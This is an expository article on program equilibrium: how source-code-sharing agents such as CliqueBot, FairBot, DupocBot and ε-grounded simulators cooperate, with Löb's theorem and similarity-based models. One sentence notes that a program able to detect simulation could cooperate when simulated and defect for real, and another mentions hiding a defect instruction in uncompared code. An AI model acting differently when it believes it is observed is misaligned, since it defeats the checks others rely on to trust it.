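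10*f*(1 − *f*) + 2*f*² = 10*f* − 8*f*²

which is never more than 3.125. The rest is lost because the players sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way.

Kalai and colleagues close this gap with their commitment folk theorem. They prove that any finite two-player game has a single set of devices with which every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its punishment payoff results from some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices. This includes payoffs that need a shared coin. The devices are also voluntary, in that a player can always choose to play the base game with no commitment, and the other player's device then can't respond to the action chosen.

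The proof gives each device three parts:

- a plan, which assigns a probability to every pair of actions, or a symbol for opting out
- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action

If the two plans are the same, the rules add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result selects a pair of actions from the plan. If the plans differ or either player has opted out, both players take their fallback actions.

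In the fighting game, the plan could be that Player 1 fights alone if the result is below 0.5 and Player 2 fights alone otherwise. Say Player 1 submits 0.7 and Player 2 submits 0.6. Dropping the 1 from their sum, 1.3, leaves 0.3, so Player 1 fights and Player 2 gives way.

In equilibrium, both players name the same plan and pick their numbers at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Player 1 can't steer the result by choosing a particular number, because Player 2's random number makes every fractional part of the sum equally likely, whatever Player 1 submits. Two people can simulate a fair coin flip in the same way by each secretly writing down 1 or 2 at random and checking whether the numbers match.

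If Player 1 names a different plan or opts out, it faces Player 2's fallback action. Player 2 has drawn that action from the mixed strategy that holds Player 1 to its punishment payoff, so Player 1 can't gain by deviating as long as the original plan offers at least that payoff. The same reasoning applies to Player 2, which completes the proof.

The result depends on excluding devices that can react to the other player's number or fallback action. An ordinary program that read the other player's whole file could react to both. Kalai and colleagues suggest that cryptography might help hide the numbers. Each player could submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and only that player would know which until both sides revealed the factors. They also accept that their devices are mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life. The theorem therefore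 shows what a well-chosen set of devices could achieve, but someone would still have to build the set and get both players to use it.

### Bad bargains are equilibria too

The same reasoning that supports fair outcomes also supports very unequal ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players could submit a program that compares the two programs' texts and defects if they differ. If the texts are identical, the program cooperates when it plays as Player 1. When it plays as Player 2, it flips a coin and cooperates on heads but defects on tails.

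Half the time both cooperate, and half the time Player 2 exploits Player 1. Player 1 averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and Player 2 averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Player 1 has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would get it at most 0. Player 2 could do even better by cooperating just over a third of the time, which would raise its average to nearly 2.67 and leave Player 1 with slightly more than 0.

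A private coin would work here as well as a shared one, because only Player 2's action depends on it. In this version of the Dilemma, programs never need a shared coin to reach a particular pair of average payoffs. Player 1's expected payoff is 3*q* − *p*, which depends only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether they cooperate at the same time.

The unequal bargain remains even after wasteful outcomes are ruled out, because no other arrangement would make Player 1 better off without making Player 2 worse off. Disclosure makes agreements enforceable, but it doesn't give the players a reason to choose a fair one. If each player insists on the program text it prefers, the texts won't match and both programs will defect.

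Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises remains one when players submit programs that always play those actions. If Player 2 submits "always defect", Player 1 can't get more than 0 with any program.

The equilibrium in which both players submit "always defect" is easier to leave than the one in which both hunt hare in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who goes after the stag alone does worse, but a player who submits CliqueBot against "always defect" still gets 0. If the other player will submit either "always defect" or an exact copy of CliqueBot, then even a small chance of a copy makes CliqueBot the better choice.

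Talk also becomes more useful. Suppose Player 1 announces that it will submit the exact text of CliqueBot, and Player 2 believes this and submits the same text. Player 1 then gets 2 if it keeps its word and at most 0 if it submits anything else. A player who means to defect gains nothing by lying, because the other player's CliqueBot will defect against it. So a player's statement about which program it will submit can be credible, even though "I will cooperate" was not.

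Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about contracts. An estate agent may have a huge number of possible contracts, and a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They are very unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but a non-binding conversation makes it fairly likely.

### One extra comment ends cooperation

CliqueBot cooperates only if the two programs' texts match exactly. If one player adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) and the other doesn't, the texts differ and both programs defect. If there are ten equally good ways of writing CliqueBot and each player picks one at random, the programs match one time in ten and each player's average payoff is 0.2 instead of 2. Oesterheld calls the equilibrium brittle for this reason, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer)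 makes the same criticism of all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

CliqueBot also defects against programs that would have been willing to cooperate. Oesterheld compares it with four other programs designed to cooperate in the Dilemma. With suitable settings, those four all cooperate with one another, even though they work in quite different ways. But when any of them is paired with CliqueBot, both programs defect.

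In the Dilemma, players whose programs don't match lose only what they would have gained from cooperating. CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, so it never gets less than 0. Tennenholtz's general program can do more damage in other games. In Snowdrift, where each player would rather the other did the work, a player punishes by refusing to work. If a stray comment in the code makes each program treat the other's owner as the deviator, both refuse, which is the worst outcome for both. Two players who hadn't disclosed their programs might well have done better.

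How much this matters in practice depends on where the programs come from. Two people who use copies of the same commercial agent might have matching programs without trying. But the compared text has to include everything that affects the agent's behaviour, or a player could hide an instruction to defect in the part that nobody compares. The match would then break if the two owners gave their agents different instructions, or if only one of them had installed an update.

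Ignoring comments and spacing would be easy, but recognising every program that behaves the same way is much harder, because no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Some designs partly solve this problem. Nakayama, for instance, generalised Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run their opponents, and so respond identically to any two opponents that act alike.

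Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes made a related criticism of devices that recognise only the devices used in equilibrium. Such devices work well at the equilibrium but respond crudely to all others. A flexible lawyer, for example, treats a ruthless opponent and a generous one the same way unless the generous one is also a flexible lawyer. In Peters and Szentes's own model, published in 2012, players submit contracts in a formal language, and each contract sets an action based on a numerical code for the other's full text. Such a contract can distinguish between unfamiliar contracts instead of treating them all as deviations.

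## How can two programs cooperate when each waits for the other?

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that would have cooperated. A more flexible program would respond to the other program's behavior instead of its text, cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting otherwise. But when both players submit a program like this, each program's action depends on the other's, and it isn't obvious how to determine either one.

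The most direct way to learn what a program does is to run it. Suppose program 1 runs program 2 on program 1's code, and program 2 chooses its action by running program 1. That copy of program 1 then runs program 2 again, and the calls never end, so neither program acts.

Researchers have found two main ways to avoid an endless wait. A program can look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, without running the opponent. Or it can run the opponent but occasionally cooperate without checking, so that the chain of calls eventually stops.

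### Looking for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call their basic program FairBot. It cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so they can write "program 2 cooperates with program 1" as a statement of arithmetic.

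FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it easily finds a proof that the program will do so, and defects against one that always defects, because there is no such proof to find. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is hard to predict because each FairBot seems to need the other to go first, which suggests that neither finds a proof and both defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this match. At first, none of them gave the right answer for a valid reason.

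### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's result rests on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". The theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano Arithmetic proves P.

The condition □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. A sound system such as arithmetic can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though the condition sounds harmless. Critch explains why with the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the hypothesis, and arithmetic would have proved something false.

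The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". A standard technique in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then "if S has a proof, then P" has a proof too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe, so "S has a proof" also has a proof.
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of P.
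4. By the theorem's condition, a proof of P makes P true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if S has a proof, then P. But that is S, so we have just proved S.
6. Since S has a proof, P follows.

Arithmetic can carry out every one of these steps itself, so it proves P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two FairBots needn't have the same code. Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

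1. □B → A, because FairBot 1 cooperates if B has a proof.
2. □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 5.

Line 6 supplies the proof that each FairBot was searching for, so both cooperate. Mutual defection looked just as consistent at the outset. The outcome is cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will, so a proof that both will cooperate causes them to do so.

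FairBot is also unexploitable. It cooperates only when Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates, and as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. So if Player 2 submits FairBot, Player 1 gets 2 when FairBot cooperates and at most 0 when FairBot defects. Player 1 can get 2 by also submitting FairBot, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

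No program can get 3 against FairBot, even by switching to defection at the last moment. Critch imagines two programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time, so that neither answer can affect the other. But if one program printed "defect", it would be a program that defects, so its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates and would have defected too.

Two FairBots can cooperate without having identical source code. They can be written in different programming languages and use different axioms, provided both sets of axioms are strong enough to contain the shared reasoning. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme example of two FairBots that cooperate even though their axioms contradict each other. One set includes the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other includes the assumption that it isn't.

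### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds proofs that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator cooperates even with that program, so PrudentBot defects against the cooperator and gets 3. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Whether it is an improvement depends on whose payoffs we count, because compared with FairBot's result, PrudentBot gains 1 and the unconditional cooperator loses 3.

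Barasz and colleagues prove that, within the class of programs they study, a program can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against the unconditional cooperator by considering only how its opponent treats it. It also needs some test involving a third program.

The test also needs stronger axioms. When PrudentBot faces FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, which means proving that FairBot's search fails. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that the defector cooperates, and the search would succeed. So the proof has to rule out an inconsistency, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano Arithmetic alone for both tests, it would no longer cooperate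 with its own copies.

### Programs with a limited budget

No one could run FairBot as defined so far, because it has to defect when no proof exists, and no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch therefore studied a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if there are none. Later work calls this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

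Limiting proof length seems to bring back the original problem. The proof that two DupocBots cooperate must show that searches through proofs of up to *k* characters succeed, and it must itself fit within *k* characters. It could never fit if it had to repeat those searches.

Two DupocBots can cooperate because a version of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs. Let p(*k*) be the statement that two DupocBots with budget *k* cooperate, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters". By the definition of DupocBot, they cooperate if such a proof exists, so □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*), and a single argument proves this for every *k* at once. Critch shows that p(*k*) then has a proof for every *k* above some threshold. The reasoning is the same for every budget, so the proof grows mainly because the number *k* takes more space to write down. A budget of 10¹⁰⁰ characters takes only 333 binary digits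 to write. The budget therefore grows much faster than the proof, and once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within it.

This relies on an assumption about how much longer a proof gets when it has to verify another proof. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the length to grow in proportion to the length of the proof being verified. Duclaux and colleagues could prove only a much weaker bound for the system they use, a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are tiny compared with the budget.

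DupocBots can also cooperate when their code and budgets differ. Critch proves that two such programs cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program also needs extra budget that grows with the length of its opponent's code.

These results describe what the programs would do, but running them to see it is impractical. The proofs show that a sufficient budget exists but don't calculate its size. Even an alphabet of ten symbols allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 100 characters, far too many to check. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use mathematical argument to determine what their programs do, without running the searches.

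PrudentBot fares worse under a budget. It has to prove that its opponent's search fails, and a proof that no proof of up to *k* characters exists may itself take more than *k* characters. Whether it fits depends on how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction, which is an open question in logic. Duclaux and colleagues show that, at large budgets, a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself if the proofs it needs fit within the budget. If they don't, both programs defect in each match.

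### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot defects unless it has a reason to cooperate. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", does the opposite. It searches for a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates if it finds none. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* had listed their match as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their proof system in 2026, showing that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates whatever budget the two share, so DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1.

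The argument doesn't require analyzing how the searches run. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns CupodBot back into DupocBot. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the two words in a valid proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. So if a search succeeds, the swapped search also succeeds, and a program's swapped version always takes the opposite action.

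Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The result is the same match with the players in each other's seats, but with every action reversed. If DupocBot cooperated in the original match, the CupodBot now in its seat must defect. The two programs therefore take opposite actions. Because DupocBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates.

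In this match, DupocBot defects by default because it finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates by default because it finds no proof that DupocBot defects. Each program fails to prove something true about the other. Two DupocBots avoid this failure because each one's cooperation is evidence for the other's, which lets Löb's theorem apply.

By the same symmetry, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the proof that two DupocBots cooperate gives a proof that two CupodBots defect. At large enough budgets, then, CupodBot defects against its own copy, even though it was designed to cooperate unless it found a proof that its opponent would defect.

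It isn't clear how far the result for DupocBot against CupodBot extends to other proof systems. Earlier work allowed any extension of Peano Arithmetic that handled proofs efficiently enough. Duclaux and colleagues built a specific one, adding two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which. They also count every symbol equally when measuring a proof's length, and they name programs so that swapping the actions turns one program's name into the other's.

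If a system coded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, swapping them could make a proof that had fitted the budget too long. The argument would then fail, though the outcome might still be the same. Duclaux and colleagues' result is very secure within their system, because they checked it with Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof.

### Running the opponent, with a way to stop

A program can do without proofs if it has a way to end the chain of simulations. Oesterheld proposed such a program in 2019, the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program with its own code as the input and copies the result.

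When two of these programs meet, program 1 usually runs program 2, which usually runs program 1, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of cooperating without running the other program, which ends the chain. The run before it copies that cooperation, and so does each earlier run, back to the original program. Both programs therefore always cooperate. The chain still ends if only one of them has an ε above 0.

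A chain contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the original. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs for each player's program, and about 0.6% of chains exceed 100 runs.

Now suppose Player 1 submits a program that always defects. The ε-grounded program cooperates blindly with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection, so Player 1 gets 3 with probability ε and 0 the rest of the time, for an average of 3ε. Cooperating would have earned 2. A pair of ε-grounded programs is thus an equilibrium when

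3ε ≤ 2, or ε ≤ 2/3.

With ε = 0.05, a defector averages 0.15. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help, because the payoff then lies on a straight line between 2 and 3ε. The ε-grounded program is slightly exploitable, since it averages −0.05 against the defector.

The condition ε ≤ 2/3 is the same as 1 − ε ≥ 1/3, and 1/3 was also the lowest discount factor at which permanent retaliation supports cooperation in the repeated Dilemma. The thresholds match because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game played before anyone acts. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor, and the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

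All of this assumes that a program can't detect whether it is being simulated. If Player 1's program could, it could cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3.

### Three or more players

With three players, an ε-grounded program would naturally simulate both of the others. Each of those would simulate two more, and with ε = 0.05 the average number of simulations would grow by a factor of 1.9 at every level, reaching about 613 at the tenth. Cooper and colleagues show that the process may also never finish. If ε is below one half, it finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which here is about 5%.

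Simulating one other player at random avoids the explosion, and it works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where anyone who sees a defection can punish the whole group by defecting. It fails when the punishment has to target the defector. Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone or keep 8 for themselves, while player 1 can only move 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing an earlier defection by player 3, so it doesn't know whom to fine.

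One solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below a threshold ε and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. If the count is 0, the program acts without simulating any players. Otherwise, it simulates all the players in each of those earlier rounds by running their programs with the start of the list removed. Each simulated program therefore gets a smaller count, so the process must end. A simulated program doesn't receive the removed numbers, so it can't determine whether there are later rounds, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

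Most of the simulations would still be duplicates, and for small ε there would be enough of them to make the expected running time infinite. If the programs store their results, three players with ε = 0.05 need an average of 19 earlier rounds with three simulations each, or 57 simulations in all.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where these programs share random numbers. For any number of players, the programs can sustain every achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its punishment payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their randomness. Tennenholtz's programs had to compare texts to get a similar result, whereas these respond only to what other programs do.

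### What private randomness can't achieve

If each program has only its own private random numbers, simulation no longer supports every outcome. Cooper and colleagues demonstrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers, and if two of them do so, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. One lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates must act together to punish him.

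Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two pirates simulate it independently, so each sees a defection at most 3/4 of the time. Both hire a lawyer in only 9/16 of cases, and pirate 1 doesn't necessarily defect in those cases. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others punish by defecting instead. Both are more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

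Better-designed simulations can't fix this. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to essentially any programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, as long as the programs are guaranteed to halt no matter what their opponents do. Researchers don't yet know exactly which outcomes such programs can reach.

However, the programs don't need shared randomness if every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. In such games, they can reach any outcome that independent strategies can produce and that gives everyone strictly more than the punishment payoff, because average payoffs don't depend on whether two punishments happen together. The Dilemma and the game in which player 1 moves payoffs between the others are both of this kind. In the second game, a player gains 5 by defecting and loses 6 if caught. Since the others catch a defector with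 probability at least 1 − ε, cooperation holds if ε is below 1/6.

### Watching the same simulation

Agents could also watch one simulation together instead of each running its own. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a hypothetical device that takes both agents' code, simulates the agents playing each other, and shows both the result before they act.

One simulation isn't enough to make the agents cooperate. After watching it, the real agents know that they are real and that nothing they do now will affect what the other agent sees, so they defect. The simulated agents may cooperate, but only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

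*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* addresses this by letting the simulated agents use the simulation device too, along with the agents they simulate, and so on. The device has some chance, say 1%, of refusing each attempt. The deepest pair of agents acts without having seen any simulation, the next pair sees what the deepest pair did, and so on up to the real pair, which sees the whole sequence. On average there are 99 simulated pairs for each real one, and no agent can tell whether it is real or simulated.

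Suppose each agent defects if it has seen a defection and cooperates otherwise. If an agent defects, there is a 1% chance that it is real and gets 3. Otherwise, the pair above will see the defection and defect, as will every pair above that, and the real agents will get 0. The agent therefore expects 0.03 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the base game forever with a discount factor of 0.99. The real agents see no simulations with probability 0.01, one simulation with probability 0.01 × 0.99, two with probability 0.01 × 0.99², and so on. These probabilities equal the weights that the repeated game gives to the payoffs in its first round, second round, third round, and so on.

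Folk theorems for repeated games therefore carry over, so bad outcomes are possible too. The agents might always defect, or one might have to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, because the other would otherwise defect at every higher level. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared random numbers as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device, so the agents may not need anyone to build and run it for them.

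### Do provers and simulators cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld shows that two players who want to cooperate can do so even if they choose different methods. One example is DupocBot playing against the ε-grounded program, with no limit on the length of proofs. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. The ε-grounded program either cooperates immediately or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. The existence of a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would therefore lead it to cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

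Another program in Oesterheld's comparison, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This follows directly when the opponent is the ε-grounded program, because that program will copy CIMCIC's cooperation.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded program. Its second test requires proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector, but the ε-grounded program cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot would treat it as exploitable and defect. Oesterheld's modified version requires only proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with at least some minimum probability, which can be at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot that requires 95% will cooperate and one that requires 96% won't. The two designers would have to choose compatible numbers, so a little of CliqueBot's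 coordination problem remains.

Oesterheld deliberately leaves proof budgets out of the analysis. This omission probably matters little for DupocBot, given Critch's bounded theorem. It matters more for PrudentBot, because it is still unclear how long it takes to certify that a search has failed.

### What each method costs

A proof-based program doesn't have to run its opponent, and a sound proof rules out exploitation. But its author needs a proof system that can describe the opponent's code, and the search for a proof may take far too long to finish. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network.

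Simulation works even on an opponent that nobody understands, as long as the opponent's program can be run and finishes. It requires choosing a value for ε, however. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the expected loss to an unconditional defector from 0.05 to 0.01, but raises the average chain from 20 runs to 100. Each run takes as much computation as the opponent's program does. Against DupocBot, the simulating program would have to carry out DupocBot's proof search, so it wouldn't avoid the computation that proofs require.

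Simulation looks like the more practical of the two for agents built on language models, but it takes more than running the right model. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* points out that such an agent's output depends on its weights, its initial prompt and settings such as how much randomness it uses. A simulation that leaves out the owner's private instructions therefore simulates a different agent.

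## How much must agents know about each other to cooperate?

Programs that search for proofs or run simulations need their opponent's complete code, but most agents will know less than that about each other. Philosophers had already encountered this problem with people, who can partly read each other's characters.

### Gauthier's translucent people

In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier asks when it is rational to be the kind of person who keeps agreements. The question goes back to Hobbes's *Leviathan*. As *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts, Hobbes replies there to the Foole, a character who doubts that anyone has reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more.

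Gauthier compares two dispositions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector (his "straightforward maximiser") always defects. A conditional cooperator (his "constrained maximiser") cooperates with anyone it takes to be another conditional cooperator and defects against everyone else. He calls people translucent because others can judge their disposition, but sometimes get it wrong.

Which disposition does better depends on the payoffs and on three numbers:

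- *p*, the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other
- *q*, the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for one of its own kind and gets exploited
- *r*, the share of conditional cooperators in the population

A conditional cooperator meets another with probability *r*. If they recognise each other, each gets 2, and if not, both defect and get 0. With probability 1 − *r* it meets a defector, who exploits it with probability *q*, leaving it with −1. Its expected payoff is therefore

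2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

A defector gets 3 whenever it fools a conditional cooperator and 0 otherwise, so it expects 3*rq*. Conditional cooperators do better when the first expression is larger than the second. Dividing by 2*rq* turns this into

*p*/*q* > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*

*p* must be more than twice *q* when half the population are conditional cooperators, and more than six times *q* when only a tenth are. Even if almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, *p* must be more than 1.5 times *q*, because fooling someone yields a payoff of 3 and cooperating yields only 2.

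Being more trusting doesn't necessarily help, since it raises both *p* and *q*. Success depends on how well people can tell the two dispositions apart. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only if they make up more than a sixth of the population. A few who joined a population of defectors would therefore do worse than the defectors, though they would do well in a population that already cooperated.

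Gauthier's calculation assumes that two conditional cooperators either both recognise each other or both defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation. For example, one conditional cooperator may recognise the other, who fails to recognise it in return and defects by mistake. With the payoffs used here, such accidents help conditional cooperators on average. If each recognises the other independently with probability *s*, each expects 3*s* − *s* = 2*s*, so *s* replaces *p* in the condition. The chance that both recognise each other is only *s*², or 0.64 when *s* = 0.8, so counting only mutual recognition makes the condition harder to meet than it should be.

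Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument fails as an account of strategic choice. It works for one person entering a population of people who simply follow rules, but in a population of rational people, everyone is choosing a disposition, and *r* depends on what they choose.

The argument only partly survives when we treat the choice of disposition as a game. If everyone else is a conditional cooperator, joining them earns 2*p* and defecting earns 3*q*, so universal conditional cooperation is an equilibrium when *p* is at least 1.5 times *q*. But if everyone else is a defector, a lone conditional cooperator gets −*q* and a defector gets 0, so universal defection is an equilibrium too. Translucency has turned the Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, which is an improvement but doesn't determine which equilibrium rational people will reach.

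In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (2009) describes Gauthier's conclusion as being about how an agent should be disposed to choose. One objection is that people could still change their minds at the last moment. Danielson avoided this objection by treating the players as programs.

### Cooperating with whoever is similar

Gauthier's *p* and *q* describe how often recognition succeeds, but not what the agents see. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies one case, in which each agent sees only a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two agents' policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might learn that the same code base produced them both.

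An agent with the simplest policy of this kind cooperates if the difference it sees is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. The difference between two such policies is the gap between their thresholds. Each agent sees this gap plus its own random noise, which here is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose Player 1 submits a threshold of 0.5 and Player 2 submits 0.75. The gap is 0.25, so Player 1 cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and Player 2 only if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. If both submit 1, the gap is 0 and the noise can never raise either reading above the threshold, so both always cooperate.

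That pair of thresholds is an equilibrium. Suppose Player 1 lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − *x*, for some small *x*. Player 2 now sees a difference that is larger by *x*, so its chance of cooperating falls by *x*. Player 1 sees the same larger difference and has a lower threshold, so its own chance falls by 2*x*. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so Player 1 gains 2*x* from cooperating less but loses 3*x* because Player 2 does too. Once *x* passes one half, Player 1 never cooperates, so it has nothing more to gain by lowering its threshold further. Raising the threshold doesn't help either. Player 1's threshold and the difference it sees rise by the same amount, so its own behaviour stays the same, but Player 2 cooperates less.

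The same reasoning works for any common threshold between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with this kind of noise and a benefit at least twice the cost of cooperating, the only equilibria are these pairs of equal thresholds and the pairs in which both thresholds are 0 or below, where both players defect. At a common threshold of 0.3, each player cooperates 30% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.6. The players therefore still have an equilibrium selection problem, but it is milder than in the general program game because both prefer a common threshold of 1.

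The shape of the noise matters in this model, but the amount doesn't, because if the noise doubles, the players can double their thresholds and get the same payoffs. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, two copies will sometimes look very different and defect, whatever finite threshold they use. They can avoid this only by cooperating no matter what, but then each player gains by always defecting, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the benefit is exactly twice the cost and the noise follows a bell curve, the common threshold can't be above the curve's peak, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

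Oesterheld and colleagues also consider readings that players can tamper with. Suppose each player has probability *m* of making the other's reading show no difference. If both use a threshold of 1, a player who always defects gets 3 with probability *m* and at most 0 otherwise, compared with 2 for cooperating, so full cooperation stays an equilibrium as long as *m* is no more than two thirds. A measure of similarity can evidently support cooperation even when it is quite easy to fool.

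### Which measure of similarity?

A suitable measure can support more than mutual cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any outcome that gives each player at least its punishment payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. A measure with two values is enough. It is 0 if the players submit exactly the agreed policies and 1 if either submits anything else, and the policies punish whenever it is 1. Such a measure does the text comparison that CliqueBot does itself, so the theorem shows little about what ordinary similarity can do.

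A second theorem is more informative because it rules out measures designed for a particular bargain. The measure must treat the players alike and never rate another policy as closer to an agent's own than an exact copy would be. A large measured difference must also reveal little about how a player acts, so that a player can act as it likes and still appear very different from the other. The game must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must be a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates gives both players the same payoff.

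Roughly, this holds because a player who was doing worse than the other could submit a copy of the other's policy. The lopsided bargains that full access to source code allows are therefore no longer among the best equilibria. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium, and it doesn't cover games in which players who cooperate still have something else to settle. In one of the counterexamples, similarity gets two players to cooperate, but they can divide the gains 3 to 1 in either direction, and similarity doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

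### Training neural networks to use similarity

To test whether machine learning could find such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complicated one-round Dilemma. Each player's action is a function that takes ten numbers and returns three. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another full defection, and the closer a player's function is to the first, the more that player cooperates. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. For each player, a neural network chose the function after receiving a noisy measure of the average difference between the two networks' outputs.

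The networks took turns training to do better against each other's current version. In 26 runs that began with random networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Random networks don't already cooperate with similar agents, and an agent benefits from doing so only if the other agent already does.

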